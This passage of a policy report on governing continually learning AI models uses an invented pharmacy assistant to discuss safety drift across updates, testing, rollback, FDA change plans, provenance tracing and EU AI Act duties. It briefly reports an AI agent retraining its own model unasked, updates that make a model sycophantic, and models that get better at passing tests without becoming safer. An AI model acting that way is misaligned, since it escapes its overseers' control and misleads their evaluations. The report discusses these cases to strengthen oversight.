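Suppose the pharmacy firm has approved a version that refuses 99% of harmful requests. It accepts any update that scores no more than 0.5 points below the version before it. Twenty updates in a row could pass this rule while each losing the full half-point:

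$$S_{20} = 99 - 20 \times 0.5 = 89.$$

The assistant would now carry out 11% of harmful requests instead of 1%, although no single update broke the rule. The increase would take about five months at one update a week, or just over four days at Cursor's fastest pace.

The firm can prevent this by keeping the approved version as a fixed reference and adding a second rule that no update may score more than 1 point below it. Two updates that each lose half a point would then pass, but a third would fail. If the firm later wants to use a newer version as the reference, it should first test that version as thoroughly as it tested the original, so that the reference doesn't drift along with the model.

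The firm also needs to compare each update with the previous version. Suppose early updates raise the assistant's accuracy on children's doses from 80% to 90%, and a later one brings it back to 80%. The assistant is no worse than the original, but pharmacists who have come to trust its advice on children now get twice as many mistakes.

Small losses are also hard to measure. The firm's paired test of 400 requests could reliably detect a change of about 3.5 points. Detecting a half-point loss would take 49 times as many requests, or nearly 20,000, and detecting a 1-point loss would take about 4,900. The firm is therefore unlikely to notice a single half-point loss, but by comparing with the original, it can detect small losses once they add up to a large enough change.

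Frequent testing causes another problem. If a test catches an unsafe version 80% of the time, and the firm keeps adjusting and retraining after each failure, the chance that at least one of five unsafe versions gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

This assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. A firm should therefore find out why a version failed before trying again, and use new requests to confirm any later pass.

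### Limits, staged release and rollback

Limits on training data are the earliest control. The pharmacy firm could allow weekly training on corrections about doses and drug interactions, but have a pharmacist review any correction of a refusal first. It could also include examples of proper refusals in every update. Checking the data is harder than in an ordinary fine-tuning job, where the operator sees the whole dataset at once, because an attacker can spread harmful examples over several weeks so that each example looks harmless on its own.

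The firm should also limit who and what can start a training run or release a new model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that an AI agent had retrained its own model without anyone asking it to.

Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage a bad update can do, but a small trial can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 200 shops, which together receive 10,000 harmful requests a year, and the firm tries each update in ten of them for a week. Those shops would receive about ten harmful requests. If the updated model carries out 7.5% of such requests, the trial has a nearly even chance of producing no failures. Any failure may also go unnoticed, since the user got an answer. Staged release works better for common problems that people complain about, so it can't replace the test on harmful requests.

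After release, the firm needs to keep checking the model's real answers and decide in advance what result will make it stop. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "circuit-breakers" that automatically pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble. An automatic pause is useful when the next update may come before anyone has read the alarm. But false alarms can be a problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate and about 34 updates a week, a system that is working properly would still set off one or two alarms a week, and staff might start to ignore them.

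To roll back an update, the firm needs a complete saved copy of the earlier version and enough practice to restore it quickly. The firm must also remove the bad examples from its training data, or the next update may cause the same problem. Rolling back can also restore old dangers. If last week's update corrected a fatal dosing error for a medicine but also weakened the model's refusals, restoring the earlier version brings back the wrong dose. The firm could add a temporary warning about that medicine while it trains a replacement model.

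### Who approves an update

A named person should be able to stop a release and have enough time and information to decide. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets an EU code under which providers assign four kinds of responsibility for the largest risks of general-purpose models: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

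The hypothetical pharmacy firm is probably too small to need a department for each role, but it could divide the work. The head of the product could be responsible for the risk and approve each update. An engineer could run the tests and watch for problems, and the directors could set the limits and hear about any exceptions. Someone outside the product team could check that the others had followed the rules. The person who approves an update shouldn't be the only one who checks whether the approval was justified, especially if their bonus depends on releasing it.

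Nobody could seriously review more than 30 updates a week. On a faster cycle, the named person would approve the rules and tests, decide on any version that fell outside them, and regularly read a sample of answers from versions that passed automatically. Testers also need a direct way to reach that person. In OpenAI's case, people noticed that something was wrong but were overruled.

### FDA change plans for medical devices

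The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. The agency normally reviews a device at one point in time, expects the device to stay largely the same, and requires a new application for significant changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a 2022 law lets manufacturers avoid some of these applications by including a predetermined change plan in their first one.

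FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides such a plan into three parts. The right-hand column shows what a plan for the invented pharmacy assistant might contain.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software will make them automatically | Weekly training on reviewed corrections about doses and interactions, for pharmacists only |
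| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set beforehand | No more than 1 point below the original on 5,000 harmful requests; ten shops before the rest |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | Better dosage advice weighed against weaker refusals, both for one update and for a year of them |

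The guidance recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the latest version. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer should also state how users will learn about updates, whether there is a plan to go back to an earlier version, and how test data will be kept separate from training data. A company could adopt all of these practices for a general chatbot.

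Other parts of the FDA's approach would be harder to apply to general models. The FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. In its hypothetical example, software warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. But if the retrained software can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise that ability. Almost any update to a general model might add or remove an ability, often one that nobody thought to list. An update can also make a model sycophantic, a change that OpenAI would almost certainly not have listed in advance.

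The plans are also legally enforceable. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally can no longer sell the device legally, and the FDA can go to court or seize the device. A company that ignores a voluntary plan for its own chatbot faces no such penalty.

Practical experience with these plans is still limited. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

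There is even less experience with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the agency cleared one from a company called UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol, which may explain why the two sources disagree. Such a product is very different from a general model that learns from its users.

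In August 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments on how the agency should regulate these devices, but it did not set policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the current rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but generative AI may change continuously, or perform worse over time without any distinct change. Lenz thinks that change plans could help, but that the rules may also need updating.

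According to Innolitics, the paper also includes the question of what should happen when the supplier of the underlying model changes it and the device manufacturer does not. The consultancy advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes. A pharmacy chain that used a hosted model would need the same terms, because an approval process is of little use if the supplier can change the model without notice.

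### Testing where a system could go

All these controls test versions that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also study a system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. Testing the system fully after every change would be ideal, but it isn't feasible when the system changes constantly and differently for each user. An operator could instead find out beforehand how learning tends to change the system's behaviour.

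Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long series of simulated sessions. Some copies would interact with ordinary users who react to their answers, and others with attackers. At intervals, the evaluators would test each copy with learning switched off, because a system that learns from its tests may get better at passing them without becoming safer.

The pharmacy firm could run 100 copies of its model through a simulated year of corrections. If three of them began explaining how to get around purchase limits, the firm could look for what their corrections had in common and keep such corrections out of the real training data. It could also use the runs to train a monitor that forecasts whether the live system will develop the same behavior.

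Forecasting may be impossible in some systems. Suppose two copies start with a tiny difference $d_0$ in their internal state. After $n$ updates the difference is roughly

$$d_n \approx d_0 e^{\lambda n},$$

where $\lambda$ describes how quickly differences grow or shrink. With an invented value of −0.1, the difference after 20 updates is about one-seventh of its original size, so the copies are becoming more alike. With a value of 0.1, it is more than seven times as large and still growing. Weather forecasts have this problem, which is why they fail beyond a certain number of days even though scientists understand the physics well.

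No number of safe simulation runs can rule out a danger, although one bad run is enough to prove it exists. A system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. Even if all 100 of the pharmacy firm's copies stay safe, the true risk could still be about 3%, and that estimate only holds if the simulated pharmacists behave like real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues make this argument without reporting experiments of their own, so nobody knows yet how serious these obstacles are in practice. They propose starting with the memory features that people already use and designing future systems to be easier to predict, for example by stopping a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. Limiting learning seems practical even without good forecasts. The pharmacy firm could reset its assistant to the approved version every few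 months and retrain it on the corrections that had proved useful.

Simulated histories may also be poor copies of real ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that months of real work produce memories that build on one another, which would be hard to recreate before release. Testing the live system at regular intervals avoids that problem but costs more. The post suggests that ordinary tests will probably be good enough if the learning is stored as text and has firm limits.

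### When every user has a different version

Separate versions for each user add to all of this work. If each of the 200 shops had its own version of the pharmacy assistant, a weekly test of 5,000 requests per version would total one million requests. A consumer product with a million personal versions would need five billion requests a week.

Testing a random sample of versions takes less work than testing every one, but it can miss rare problems. If one version in 1,000 has become unsafe, a sample of 300 will miss every unsafe version about 74% of the time. The operator would do better to focus on versions that have changed the most, or whose users often argue with refusals, while still testing some at random. It could also give everyone the same weights and store personal differences in a memory of limited size. It could then test the shared weights thoroughly and clear a user's memory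 if something goes wrong.

Change plans for medical devices already have to state whether every device will get the same update and, if not, which local conditions justify the difference. Similarly, a pharmacy firm might decide that the AI model in a shop near a hospital needs to cover more medicines, but that every shop needs the same rules on purchase limits.

Each shop's assistant also has to be rolled back and investigated separately. Restoring the shared model may leave one shop's harmful memory in place, and replaying an incident on the standard version may not reproduce it. If a shop's assistant gives dangerous advice in the afternoon and learns from new corrections overnight, the version that gave the advice is gone by morning unless the firm saved a copy.

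## Recording and tracing where a model came from

Even a saved copy of the version that gave dangerous advice is hard to investigate if nobody knows which model it started from or what data went into it. Researchers call this information a model's provenance. Whoever modifies the model can easily record it while making the change. Working it out later from the finished model is harder, and the answer is less certain.

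### What a good record contains

A modifier should record enough about each version for someone else to repeat or undo the change. The table shows an invented record for one weekly update of the pharmacy assistant.

| Item | Entry for week 31 |
|---|---|
| Base model and version | Week 30's version, descended from release 1.2 of the developer's 70-billion-weight model |
| Data | 4,120 corrections from 163 shops and 500 examples of proper refusals; a pharmacist rejected another 212 corrections |
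| Method | LoRA add-on, one pass through the data, with the settings and random seed |
| Tests | Carried out 1.4% of 5,000 harmful requests, against 1.0% for the original; results on ordinary pharmacy questions |
| Licence | The developer's licence, including the uses it forbids and the notices it requires |
| Approval | Name of the head of product, the date, and any exception to the usual rules |

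The exact version matters because developers often release similar models under nearly the same name. The tracing tool described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) sometimes can't determine whether a fine-tuned model came from version 0.1 or 0.3 of Mistral-7B. The firm also needs to record every weekly update. If the entry for week 17 is missing, an investigator can't tell what changed that week, and the history of every later version is incomplete too.

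Modifiers usually publish part of this record in a model card, a document describing a model's intended use, performance and risks. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, also has a field where an uploader can name the base model and say whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, merged it with another model or trained an add-on for it. The field is optional, and nobody verifies the answer.

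Developers can sign a model's files so that others can detect later changes. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the files, and changing even one weight produces a different code. If the developer publishes the hash and signs it with a private key, anyone can check whether a downloaded copy matches the one the developer released. The signature doesn't prove that the developer described the training data truthfully.

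An AI bill of materials lists a model's ancestors, datasets and licences in a fixed format that software can read. The idea comes from ordinary software, where package managers automatically track a program's components. Two formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. But Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, argue that these standards will stay theoretical while so much of the information is missing. Across 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, they found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for licence and method of change empty.

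They tried to fill such gaps from each model's configuration file, a list of technical settings that the usual software needs to load the model. Useful details can remain in these files from earlier work. The one for rockchatbot, for example, still includes the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. The team's program correctly predicted a model's type 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time. A prediction could prompt an uploader to complete a field, but it is weak evidence of what licence a developer granted.

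### How many models name their parent

Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). The others include models trained from scratch, which have no parent. The large studies of the platform don't separate these from derived models whose uploaders didn't list a parent, so the number of models with an undeclared parent is unknown.

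The declared links are enough to draw large family trees, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg did for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants across five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had descendants of their own. Long chains also seem to account for a small part of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models two or more changes away from the original.

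A derived model tends to have less documentation than the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If the pharmacy chain reads only the software firm's card, it might never see the developer's warnings about the base model.

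Researchers disagree about how many models have a model card. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, but a few months earlier Horwitz and colleagues had reported that most models had none. Having a card also doesn't guarantee useful documentation, since the shortest one Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long.

### How licence terms get lost

Licence terms disappear in a similar way. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes a model on to pass on the terms too. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% had different licences, usually with fewer restrictions on the child. When descendants of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids particular uses. A change of licence isn't always a breach, because some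 licences allow it.

More terms disappear when people build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into about 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application dropped restrictive terms. Licences written specially for AI models, which often limit use, were kept only 0.4% of the time. The team compared licences by fixed rules, so the conflicts it found are probable ones rather than legal findings. Its software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most were probably avoidable.

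Even a permissive licence usually requires people to keep its text and the copyright notice. A later study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did include both the text and the notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Lost restrictions matter more for safety than lost notices. If the developer's licence bans medical use without a pharmacist's supervision and the firm relabels its model as MIT-licensed, the pharmacy chain may never learn about the ban.

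### Testing for an undeclared parent

Suppose the developer finds a dangerous flaw in its base model and wants to warn everyone whose model descends from it. The declared links will miss some of them. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on models that people can reach only through an interface. To check whether one model descends from another, the tester takes these steps:

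1. Choose a large set of random, short pieces of text. The next word should be hard to predict, because almost any model will complete "To be or not to" in the same way.
2. Give each piece of text to the suspect model and the possible parent, and record the single next token that each considers most likely.
3. Calculate how often the two agree.
4. Repeat this with several models that are certainly not the suspect's parents, known as controls.
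5. Check whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

If $f$ is the possible parent, $g$ the suspect and $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ the pieces of text, the similarity in the third step is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=g(x_j)],$$

where each term is 1 if the two models choose the same token and 0 if they don't. In an invented test with 3,000 pieces of text, the pharmacy assistant agrees with the developer's model on 47% of them and with the closest control on 32%. The gap is about 12 standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation.

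Closer results need more care, because every extra comparison is another opportunity for a chance result to look significant. Nikolić and colleagues therefore use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester calculates a p-value for each control, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. With $m$ controls and a 5% limit on the overall risk, the $k$-th smallest p-value must be no larger than

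$$\frac{0.05}{m-k+1}.$$

With four controls, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.030 and 0.040, all four are below 0.05, but the third is above its limit of 0.025, so the tester would not conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In their main experiments they didn't name a suspected parent, so the method had to pick one from many candidates or find none. With 3,000 pieces of text per model, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real links (its recall). When the researchers named a suspected parent, precision rose to nearly 100% and recall stayed about the same.

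Using more text increased recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up faint similarities that had other causes. Poor controls lowered precision more than extra text did. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one group of models and below 10% on a more varied group. Two medical models built independently by different companies may agree often because they cover the same subject, so a fair test of the pharmacy assistant would need other medical models among its controls.

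All the models in the study were small, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 176 models, including some with 7 or 8 billion weights. The test found 146 of 160 real links and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but the pharmacy assistant is still almost ten times as large as the 7- and 8-billion-weight models. The method also assumes that whoever modified the model isn't trying to hide the connection.

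### Finding several ancestors, and which model came first

A model can have more than one ancestor if someone fine-tuned it repeatedly or made it by merging two models. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for all of them. They start with a list of candidates and check whether any is closer to the model being traced than chance would explain. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffle the similarity results among the candidates 1,000 times. If the closest candidate stands out, they move it to the list of likely ancestors and test the rest again. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

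The method is designed to list every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it listed both 96% of the time, and its lists averaged 2.1 models. The tests used models of up to 3 billion weights. The method can't identify an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

Neither method can tell which model came first, because two models agree equally often whichever one the tester calls the parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get around this with examples of the tasks used in fine-tuning. Training on an example makes a model give its answer a higher probability, and later versions usually keep some of that increase. For a task $\tau$, they calculate

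$$\delta_\tau(f\to m)=\text{average of }\big(S_m(x,y)-S_f(x,y)\big),$$

where $S_m(x,y)$ is the average log-probability per token that model $m$ gives to the known answer $y$ to question $x$.

Suppose the pharmacy firm trains the developer's model on doses to make version A, then trains A on drug interactions to make version B. From A to B, the score rises only for interactions, as it should between a parent and its child. From the developer's model to B, it rises for both tasks, which suggests that the developer's model is B's grandparent. From B to A, the score for interactions falls, so B can't be A's parent. The researchers' program compares all the pairs and chooses the family tree that fits best.

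The test used 25 small family trees made for the purpose, with models of up to 8 billion weights. The program identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples and 56% of the time when it had only similar ones. Random guessing would be right 13% to 17% of the time. Comparing outputs alone, with the original model already known, was right 62% of the time with the actual examples and 51% with similar ones, so the new method was only slightly better without the training examples. The program also needs a complete list of the models and tasks in the tree. A firm that keeps its training data makes the history of its models much easier to check.

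An investigator with access to the weights can establish direction more reliably. The method that Li and colleagues propose uses a third model from the same family. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions. Seen from the parent, they lie roughly at right angles, but seen from one child, the parent and the other child lie in similar directions. If both children moved the same distance, the cosine of the angle (a measure of how closely two directions match) is about 0 at the parent and

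$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

at either child. The model with the lower value is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right for 95.3% of parent–child pairs among language models. The researchers took the correct answers from what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so any false declarations would have affected the score.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a pattern that a model already has because of how its developer trained it. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built compares fingerprints in models' weights and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take about 15 gigabytes to download. In their test, it picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main comparison and made no false matches among 107 wrong pairings, a result they describe as "no errors at this scale". The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged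 model. For one merge whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

A fingerprint match is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir say that people argued about the figure for days until they saw that unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group's analysis later went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

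A watermark is a mark that the developer adds to a model on purpose, such as a fixed answer to a secret question. It could give stronger evidence than a fingerprint because an unrelated model is unlikely to have the same mark by accident. But the developer has to add it before release, and it may make the model slightly worse. Nikolić and colleagues warn that watermarks often don't survive ordinary fine-tuning well.

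Someone can make a model's origin harder to trace by retraining it heavily, which weakens both its fingerprint and the similarity of its outputs to the original's. They can also rearrange the model's internal parts without changing its answers, which defeats fingerprints that compare weights position by position. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint based on quantities that this rearrangement doesn't change, and reports that it also survives fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a model). Fingerprints in the weights cannot detect distillation, which means training a separate model to imitate the first one's answers, because the two models share no weights.

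### False alarms in a large search

A test that works well on one suspect can produce mostly false alarms when someone uses it to search a whole platform. Suppose the developer tests 10,000 models, of which 100 really descend from its own. The test has a recall of 85%, and it wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. It would find 85 real descendants and flag

$$9{,}900 \times 0.05 = 495$$

unrelated models. Only 85 of the 580 flagged models, or about 15%, would be real.

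The 5% is an assumption. Nikolić and colleagues use 5% as a statistical threshold, but that doesn't measure how often the whole test raises a false alarm. At the rate Li and colleagues measured, one in 2,400, the same search would produce about four false alarms, and about 95% of the flags would be correct. But Li and colleagues saw only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be five times as high, which would mean about 20 false alarms. It could be higher still among medical models, which may resemble one another more than the unrelated models in that experiment.

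The developer can therefore use the first test to decide which models to examine more closely. Suppose it runs a second test with the same error rates on the 580 flagged models, and the two tests make independent mistakes. About 72 real descendants and 25 unrelated models would remain, so roughly three-quarters of the models still flagged would be real descendants. Comparing weights would make a better second test than comparing more answers, because two tests based on answers would tend to make the same mistakes.

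How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it plans to do. A warning sent to an unrelated company does little harm, so the developer can accept many false alarms to reach more of the right companies. It needs much stronger evidence before accusing a company of breaking a licence.

### How Cursor disclosed Composer 2's base model

In 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a version of the coding model it retrains on customers' use, without disclosing that it had built the model on another company's. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users found references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

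Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Users also asked whether Cursor had broken the licence for Kimi K2.5, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor had used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reports that Moonshot employees at first alleged a violation but later deleted their posts. It also quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss".

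If Moonshot's account is right, Cursor had permission to use the model, but its customers still didn't know what they were using. A customer who read about a security flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to check Composer 2 for it. Robinson's figure doesn't show how much of Composer 2's behaviour came from Kimi, since a model can keep a weakness from its base through a great deal of further training. That much training could also have made the connection harder to find by comparing outputs. Users found it because of a name left in the product.

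### What provenance cannot show

Sometimes the evidence doesn't establish who copied whom. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which proposes another way to compare weights, warns that its score is "not a legal determination" and can't establish who owns a model or which of two models came first. Bin Adil and Aamir similarly claim only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular origin.

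Even a perfect family tree wouldn't show who was at fault. Suppose everyone in the pharmacy case agrees that the assistant descends from the developer's model through 31 weekly updates. The tree would look the same whether the developer concealed a weakness it knew about, the software firm skipped a safety test, or the pharmacy chain switched off a filter to get quicker answers. Investigators would still have to compare versions to find which change contributed to the harm.

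A full record would help more than the tree alone, because it could show that the firm released the week-31 version without testing it. But whether that was a breach depends on whether the firm, the developer or the chain had a duty to run the test.

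## Deciding who holds the regulatory duties for a changed model

Skipping a test breaks the law only if the law required somebody to run it. The European Union's AI Act assigns many of these duties, and it regulates models separately from systems. A model is the trained set of weights, while a system is the whole product people use, including the model, its instructions and its filters. A company that fine-tunes a model can therefore have no duties for the model but many for the system it builds.

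The AI Act's rules on models cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest rules on permitted systems cover those it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's web guide to the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

To work out who is responsible after a change, a company can ask:

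1. Who changed the model? If the original provider did, or someone acting for it, that provider keeps its duties.
2. If somebody else did, was the change significant? If so, the modifier becomes the provider of the changed model.
3. Is the finished system high-risk? Whoever develops it and sells it under their own name is its provider.
4. Has anyone since changed the system in a way its original assessment didn't plan for, or given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose? That party may become its new provider.

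### When a modifier becomes a model's provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, it doesn't say what kind of modification is enough. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, tried to fill the gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

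Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a downstream modifier counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

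Because significance is hard to measure, the guidelines give an "indicative criterion", which is met if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. They also provide fallback values for modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it.

| What the modifier knows | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
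| Only that the original model has systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of $10^{25}$ |
| Only that the original is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a third of $10^{23}$ |

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its changes for authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, so the modifier doesn't have to reconstruct how someone else trained the base model. If it releases the result under a free and open-source licence, it may be exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data.

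The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A modifier can also become the provider without crossing any compute threshold. Suppose the upstream developer clearly forbids anyone to distribute or use its model in the EU, but a software firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The European Commission would consider the firm the provider of the model, even if it hadn't changed the weights. A firm that overlooks such a ban in a licence could take on far more work than it expected.

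### Applying the threshold to the pharmacy assistant

For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. In the invented pharmacy case, the developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{base}} \approx 6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 6.3\times10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

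One third of that is $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP. The software firm fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens:

$$C_{\text{fine-tuning}} \approx 6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2\times10^{19} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The firm's fine-tuning is 50,000 times too small to make the firm the model's provider. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the comparison depends only on the amount of training data. The firm would need more than 5 trillion tokens, and it has 100 million.

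The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, but an error of that size wouldn't matter here. Adding up the weekly updates wouldn't matter either. If each update used 4,620 examples averaging 500 tokens, the firm would have to keep updating the model for more than 40,000 years to reach the threshold.

The firm would reach the same answer using the fallback value, since its fine-tuning is also about 800 times below $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. But the fallback is 63 times lower than the threshold based on the real figure, so a company doing much heavier training could become a provider only because the developer had kept its model's size and training data secret. Developers that publish these numbers therefore spare some of their customers extra duties.

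Cursor's Composer 2 may be a real example of a changed model above the threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that its base, Kimi K2.5, accounts for only about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably be the provider of a new model in the EU, assuming that a model specialised in coding is still general-purpose.

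### Why the threshold is so high

In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission says it wants "the vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. It expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

In explaining the threshold, the guidelines follow the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions, and to change the model enough that authorities and customers need to know. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data requires more compute. With a fixed amount, someone modifying a large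 model would become a provider more easily than someone making the same change to a small one.

These are good reasons not to make every small firm document its fine-tuning for regulators, but much weaker evidence that modifications below the threshold are safe. The experiments on harmless data showed that even brief fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on upstream developers can become ineffective when someone who modifies a model compromises its safety features.

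The Commission has a partial answer to this problem. It argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller, more common modifications and include them in its own risk assessment. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is an example of how to do this.

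But this only works for models with systemic risk. The invented base model took $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, below the $10^{25}$ threshold. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, its developer's duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and training data. The software firm has no duties as a model provider. Under the model rules, nobody has to check whether the pharmacy assistant still refuses to explain how to get around purchase limits.

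The Commission has some room to act against a small but dangerous modification. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. A short fine-tuning run that stripped the safety training from one of the most capable models could arguably meet that test. The Commission's answers to common questions apply the figure more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third of the compute. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

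The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may meet the criterion today. It expects more to meet it as modifiers use more compute, and says it may change its approach.

### The original provider's own updates

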